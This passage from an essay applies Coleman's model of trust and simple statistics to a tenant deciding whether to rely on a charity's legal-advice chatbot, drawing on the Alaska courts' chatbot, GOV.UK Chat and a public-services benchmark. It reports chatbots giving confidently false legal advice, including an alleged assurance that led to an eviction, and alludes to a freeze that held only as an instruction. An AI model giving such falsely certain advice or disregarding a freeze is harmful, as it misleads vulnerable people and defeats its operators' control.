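The rule also depends on accurate numbers. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* shows how recruiters for network marketing tell stories that make a drawback, such as having to recruit one's own friends and family, look like a benefit. A recruit who applies Coleman's rule to the recruiter's figures will then conclude that he should join. A chatbot can also distort the figures, without anyone intending it. Newsbomb's *Αγωγή κατά της OpenAI* reports a lawsuit in which a 60-year-old Danish man alleges that ChatGPT told him he could safely withhold his rent under "100% settled" tenancy law and that he could not legally end up on the street.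 His landlord evicted him in June 2026. No court has tested these claims, but someone who believed such an assurance would set p at 100%, and under the rule he should then go ahead however large the possible loss.

### How little experience proves

Using the charity's chatbot 20 times without being let down gives the tenant less evidence for p than it seems to, though she may feel that she already knows p.

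Suppose every answer has the same chance q of being wrong, independent of the others. The chance of n right answers in a row is then (1 − q)^n. If q were 14%, she would see 20 right answers in a row only about 5% of the time (0.86^20 = 0.049). So, at the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out error rates above about 14%, but not lower ones. In general, after n right answers in a row, she can rule out error rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

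| Flawless answers in a row | Highest error rate still open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

She would need about 750 right answers and no wrong ones to show that the chatbot meets the 99.6% threshold, and about 3,000, again with none wrong, to show that she can skip the phone call. The 86% figure is a lower limit on the chatbot's accuracy, not an estimate of it. The chatbot may be far more accurate, but 20 answers can't establish that.

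Only the answers she checked count towards n, so n may be less than 20. She knows that 20 answers caused her no trouble, but some may have been wrong without her noticing. If the chatbot told her that she could not claim for a broken boiler when she could, she would have gone without the money and never found out.

Organisations face the same limits. Alaska's courts spent more than a year building a chatbot to help people deal with a dead relative's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) quotes the courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz: "we need to be 100% accurate". The team wrote 91 test questions, but reviewing the answers took too long, so they cut the list to 16 (15 according to Court Leader, 2026). No test of any length could establish 100% accuracy. A perfect score on 91 questions would leave open an error rate of up to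 3.2%, and a perfect score on 16 would leave open up to 17%. The team chose some of the 16 because the chatbot had previously got them wrong, so passing them is stronger evidence than passing 16 easy questions.

### Updates and unusual questions

The formula treats the chance of a good answer as fixed, but in practice it changes. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, has built a chatbot for the site that lets the team switch to new models as they appear. The Alaskan team expects to repeat its checks as old models are retired. After such a change, 700 good answers from the old model are at best indirect evidence about the new one. A change in the law also weakens the earlier evidence, even if the software stays the same, because an answer that was right in April may be wrong in May.

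The tenant's question may also differ from her earlier ones. Suppose a chatbot errs on 0.1% of common questions and 10% of rare ones, and one question in 20 is rare. Its overall accuracy is then 99.4%, close to the accuracy she requires. But if her question is a rare one, the chatbot has only a 90% chance of answering it correctly. She would have learned almost nothing about its accuracy on eviction deadlines from twenty good answers about repairs and deposits. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that formal testing supports trust only if the test cases resemble the cases in which people will later rely on the system.

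She also can't raise n by asking the same question 20 times. If the charity's guidance contains the wrong date, she will get that date every time, and so will every other tenant who asks.

### Evidence from other people

The tenant can't collect 750 checked answers about her own eviction, so she needs evidence that others have gathered. Manzini and colleagues sort this evidence into three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation behind it, and governance by third parties. They want evidence at all three. Good design and good internal practices are not enough, they argue, because developers can't foresee everything people will do with an assistant, and a company's commercial aims may conflict with its good practices.

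At the level of design, a user can look for published test results. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. The assistant opened to users of the GOV.UK app on 14 May, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. If the tenant's charity published the same accuracy figure, it would be far below 99.6%, but that threshold counts only errors that would make a tenant miss a deadline. The GOV.UK assessors often marked an answer as inaccurate because it covered only part of the question. If 10% of answers were inaccurate, the charity's chatbot would pass only if fewer than one in 25 of those would make a tenant miss a deadline. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many would, so a charity that wanted to help its users decide would report harmful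 errors separately.

The privacy notice is the easiest document to find when checking an organisation's practices. Mondaq's *Public Sector Due Diligence On AI Systems Needs To Improve* describes a chatbot provider that central government and many local authorities appear to use for advising carers. The chatbot asked for sick relatives' names and medical conditions, but the company's notice gave no proper legal basis for collecting them, and one of its most prominent paragraphs disclaimed all responsibility for the advice. A carer without legal training could notice that paragraph and see that it seems out of place in a privacy notice. A well-written notice is much weaker evidence, because any company can pay a lawyer to write one. An organisation's willingness to describe its own failures is harder to fake. For example, the Alaskan team told reporters that its chatbot had referred people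 to the alumni network of a law school that doesn't exist, and that the team had given up its original aim of matching the courts' human helpers.

At the third level, the evidence comes from people who neither built the chatbot nor run it. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on questions about British public services, using a set of 22,066 questions and answers based on GOV.UK pages. The quality of answers varied widely, and the models seldom declined to answer. Computer Weekly's report on the study, *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, adds that quality varied most on specialised or less common questions. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly claimed that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

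For the tenant, this is a warning about general chatbots and weaker evidence about the charity's, which may draw on the charity's own guidance. The benchmark also has its own error rate. A language model wrote the questions and expected answers, and three people reviewed a sample of 100. Even if they had found no mistakes in the final version, up to 3% of the expected answers, or about 650, could still be wrong by the 3/n rule. The benchmark can therefore reveal a bad chatbot, but it isn't accurate enough to certify one at 99.6%.

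She could also search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures to which anyone can submit. An entry about the charity's chatbot would be informative, but most people who miss a deadline don't report it, so the lack of an entry would mean little.

### Refusing a system that deserves reliance

Refusing to trust any chatbot with anything important is also a mistake. Mehrotra and colleagues recount how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s studied operators who followed automated advice even when it was clearly wrong, as well as operators who ignored control systems they should have heeded, which contributed to accidents.

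For Jacovi and colleagues, distrust is warranted only if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. A tenant who refuses every chatbot, and would still refuse after 10,000 flawless answers, is in the same position as the employee who believed in the padlock, because she could be right about a particular chatbot only by luck.

Distrust can also rest on cues. Capener, who handles complaints about anti-social behaviour in Wales, describes tenants who now use chatbots to help write well-organised letters that cite the relevant laws. Some housing officers may be tempted to dismiss these letters as machine-made spam, although the style of a letter doesn't show whether the complaint is true. Capener warns that dismissing them can lead to a formal finding against the landlord, because the ombudsman and the courts look at what a complaint contains, not who or what wrote it.

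The cost of not using a chatbot depends on what a person would do otherwise. The 99.6% bar applies if the tenant can wait for an adviser who will give her the right date. But suppose no adviser is free until July, she can't get through to the court, and without help she has a 50% chance of missing the deadline. On average, doing without the chatbot would cost her £2,500, while relying on one that misleads one user in ten would cost her £500. She should use it, even though it is far below 99.6% reliable.

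This is a strong argument for chatbots in places where human advice is scarce, and companies will no doubt use it to defend bad chatbots. But it justifies relying on a bad chatbot only while nothing better is available, and it does not excuse the charity for leaving the chatbot bad or for cutting the advisers who made the higher standard possible.

Manzini and colleagues add that distrust is probably uneven across society. Older people, and communities harmed by earlier technologies, may be more likely to refuse AI systems. If those systems come to control access to healthcare or benefits, the people who refuse them will fall further behind. Their distrust may be reasonable given what has happened to them, so telling them to be less suspicious is a poor remedy. It would be better to give them evidence they can check, and a human alternative if they remain unconvinced.

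### Who should do the checking

Ordinary users will not write out their assumptions in a table, especially if they have just received an eviction letter. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey in which 18% of British adults, and 40% of the youngest, had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. The survey comes from Uswitch, a price-comparison service, and relies on self-reports, so the exact figures deserve some caution. It is very unlikely that the other 82% were calculating p either.

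Coleman's lecture suggests that an intermediary could do it for them. He describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship until he paid £200,000. Hambros asked a bank in Amsterdam to pay, and within minutes it did. The Amsterdam bank needed to know nothing about the shipowner, because Hambros knew him and would have owed the money if he defaulted. Coleman calls such an intermediary a *guarantor*. An *adviser* also vouches for someone, but loses only its reputation if it is wrong.

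The tenant is in the same position as the Amsterdam bank, and the charity that put the chatbot on its website is vouching for it. At present the charity is probably closer to an adviser than to a guarantor. It could promise to compensate anyone who misses a deadline because of the chatbot, which would give it a strong reason to test the chatbot. But if one answer in 500 cost a tenant £5,000, the promise would cost the charity an average of £10 an answer, or £100,000 for 10,000 tenants, and many charities would rather switch the chatbot off. The company that supplies the model could bear this cost more easily, and could spread it over all its customers.

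Testing is cheaper for one organisation than for thousands of users. If 10,000 tenants a year each make a £5 phone call to check an answer, the calls cost £50,000. If the charity instead checks 3,000 answers at £5 each, it spends £15,000, and if it finds no errors, tenants with ordinary stakes can skip the call. But the charity has to test again after every update, and four rounds a year would cost £60,000, more than the phone calls. Alaska's courts found even 91 test questions too many.

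A better solution for this question is to stop the model from answering it. The charity could have its software remove dates from the chatbot's replies and show a page of deadlines that an adviser keeps up to date. Merely telling the model not to give dates would have the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze, which was also only an instruction. The page could contain an error too, but an adviser can read all of it in ten minutes, and one correction fixes it for everybody. The chatbot could still do what it is good at, such as explaining the letter to someone at eleven at night.

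Somebody also has to check the charity. Manzini and colleagues give this job to regulators, auditors, professional bodies and civil society organisations, which they call "custodians of public trust". They say these bodies should also give users a way to seek redress. The carers' chatbot suggests that such checks are sometimes missing even when the customer is a government. Officials chose its provider despite warning signs in the provider's own privacy notice.

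The tenant's decision is much simpler than the full procedure, because she only has to compare the cost of checking with the cost of being wrong. She doesn't need to know the chatbot's error rate to see that a £5 phone call is worth making when £5,000 is at stake. If she had asked the same chatbot when the charity's office opens, she could reasonably accept the answer without checking, since a mistake would only mean coming back an hour later.
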